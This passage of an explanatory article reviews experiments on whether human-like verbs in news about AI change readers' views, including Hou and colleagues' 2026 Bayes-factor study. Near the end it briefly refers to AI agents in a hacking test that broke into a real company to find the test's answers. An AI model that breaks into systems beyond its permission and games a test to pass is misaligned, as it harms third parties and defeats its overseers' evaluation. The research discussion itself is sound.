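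In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised the ratings. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, an invented AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities have banned diving there.

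Participants who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with answers that contradicted themselves. This is the best evidence here for mechanical descriptions, because it covers people's behavior as well as their opinions. It is limited, though, because participants could not type their own questions and Theta was wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on ordinary questions.

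### The same articles with and without human words

Testing the effect of the words alone requires keeping the rest of the message the same. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films, and made two versions of each. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

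Between January and May 2026, 900 Americans answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of these articles, and answered again. The researchers kept the 815 who passed a reading test. The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The effect of the wording is a difference between two changes:

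$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{human words}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{plain words}}.$$

For example, if agreement rose by 0.3 points among readers of the human version and by 0.2 points among the others, the effect would be 0.1 points.

Hou and colleagues judged the results by Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the last, which concerned teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect for seven outcomes and was inconclusive for five, and there was weak evidence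 of an effect for the one about teachers.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor about 147,000), and they lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The second result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. People can clearly change their minds about AI after one reading session, so inattention alone does not explain the lack of an effect from human words.

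The researchers also asked participants to describe a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, to see whether they had picked up human words from the articles. Readers of the warnings used more of these words afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report is only 2.7, and elsewhere they describe a slightly larger one as weak.

Bender and Inie also cite a 2024 experiment they ran with two others, which found that human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust in AI systems overall. Their case against human verbs therefore rests more on accuracy and on who gets the blame than on any general effect on trust.

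### Why the results differ

These experiments differed in how much of the message they changed. One section of the companion video presented language models as partners with intentions, which is a claim about what they are. Hou and colleagues changed the verbs and tried to keep the claims the same. Their warning articles changed the claims too, and had a large effect. Most of the results make sense if readers respond to a text's claims about AI and pay much less attention to its verbs.

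The medium may also matter, since a narrator's voice and pictures could make a message more vivid than print. Hou and colleagues' readers also had to pass a test after each article, so they probably read for content. One verb might have more influence on someone who glances at a headline on a phone, because they have little other information.

The studies also asked different questions: Petersen and Almor asked who was to blame in the case people had just read about, while Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility in new situations, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. A phrase can affect how people judge one story without changing their view of AI in general. Reading thousands of stories might change that view, but an hour-long experiment can't measure that. And since many people now talk to chatbots and already describe them in human terms, readers may supply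 the human verbs that a text leaves out.

None of these studies asked people to predict what an agent would do next, although defenders of intention words say the words help with such predictions. An experimenter could tell one group that OpenAI's models went rogue, tell another that they were trying to pass a test, and give a third a purely mechanical description. Each group would then guess what happened after the agents obtained the hidden text, or how Mythos 5 reacted to a warning. The answers are known, so the experimenter could score the guesses.

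For now, the evidence suggests that journalists should worry more about missing facts than about human verbs. "Went rogue" misleads mainly because it falsely implies that the system had abandoned its task and leaves out the hacking test. A headline such as "AI in hacking test broke into real company to find the answers" is about as short and contains two human verbs, but it would give readers a fair chance of guessing what another agent might do when it gets stuck on a test and the answers are somewhere online.
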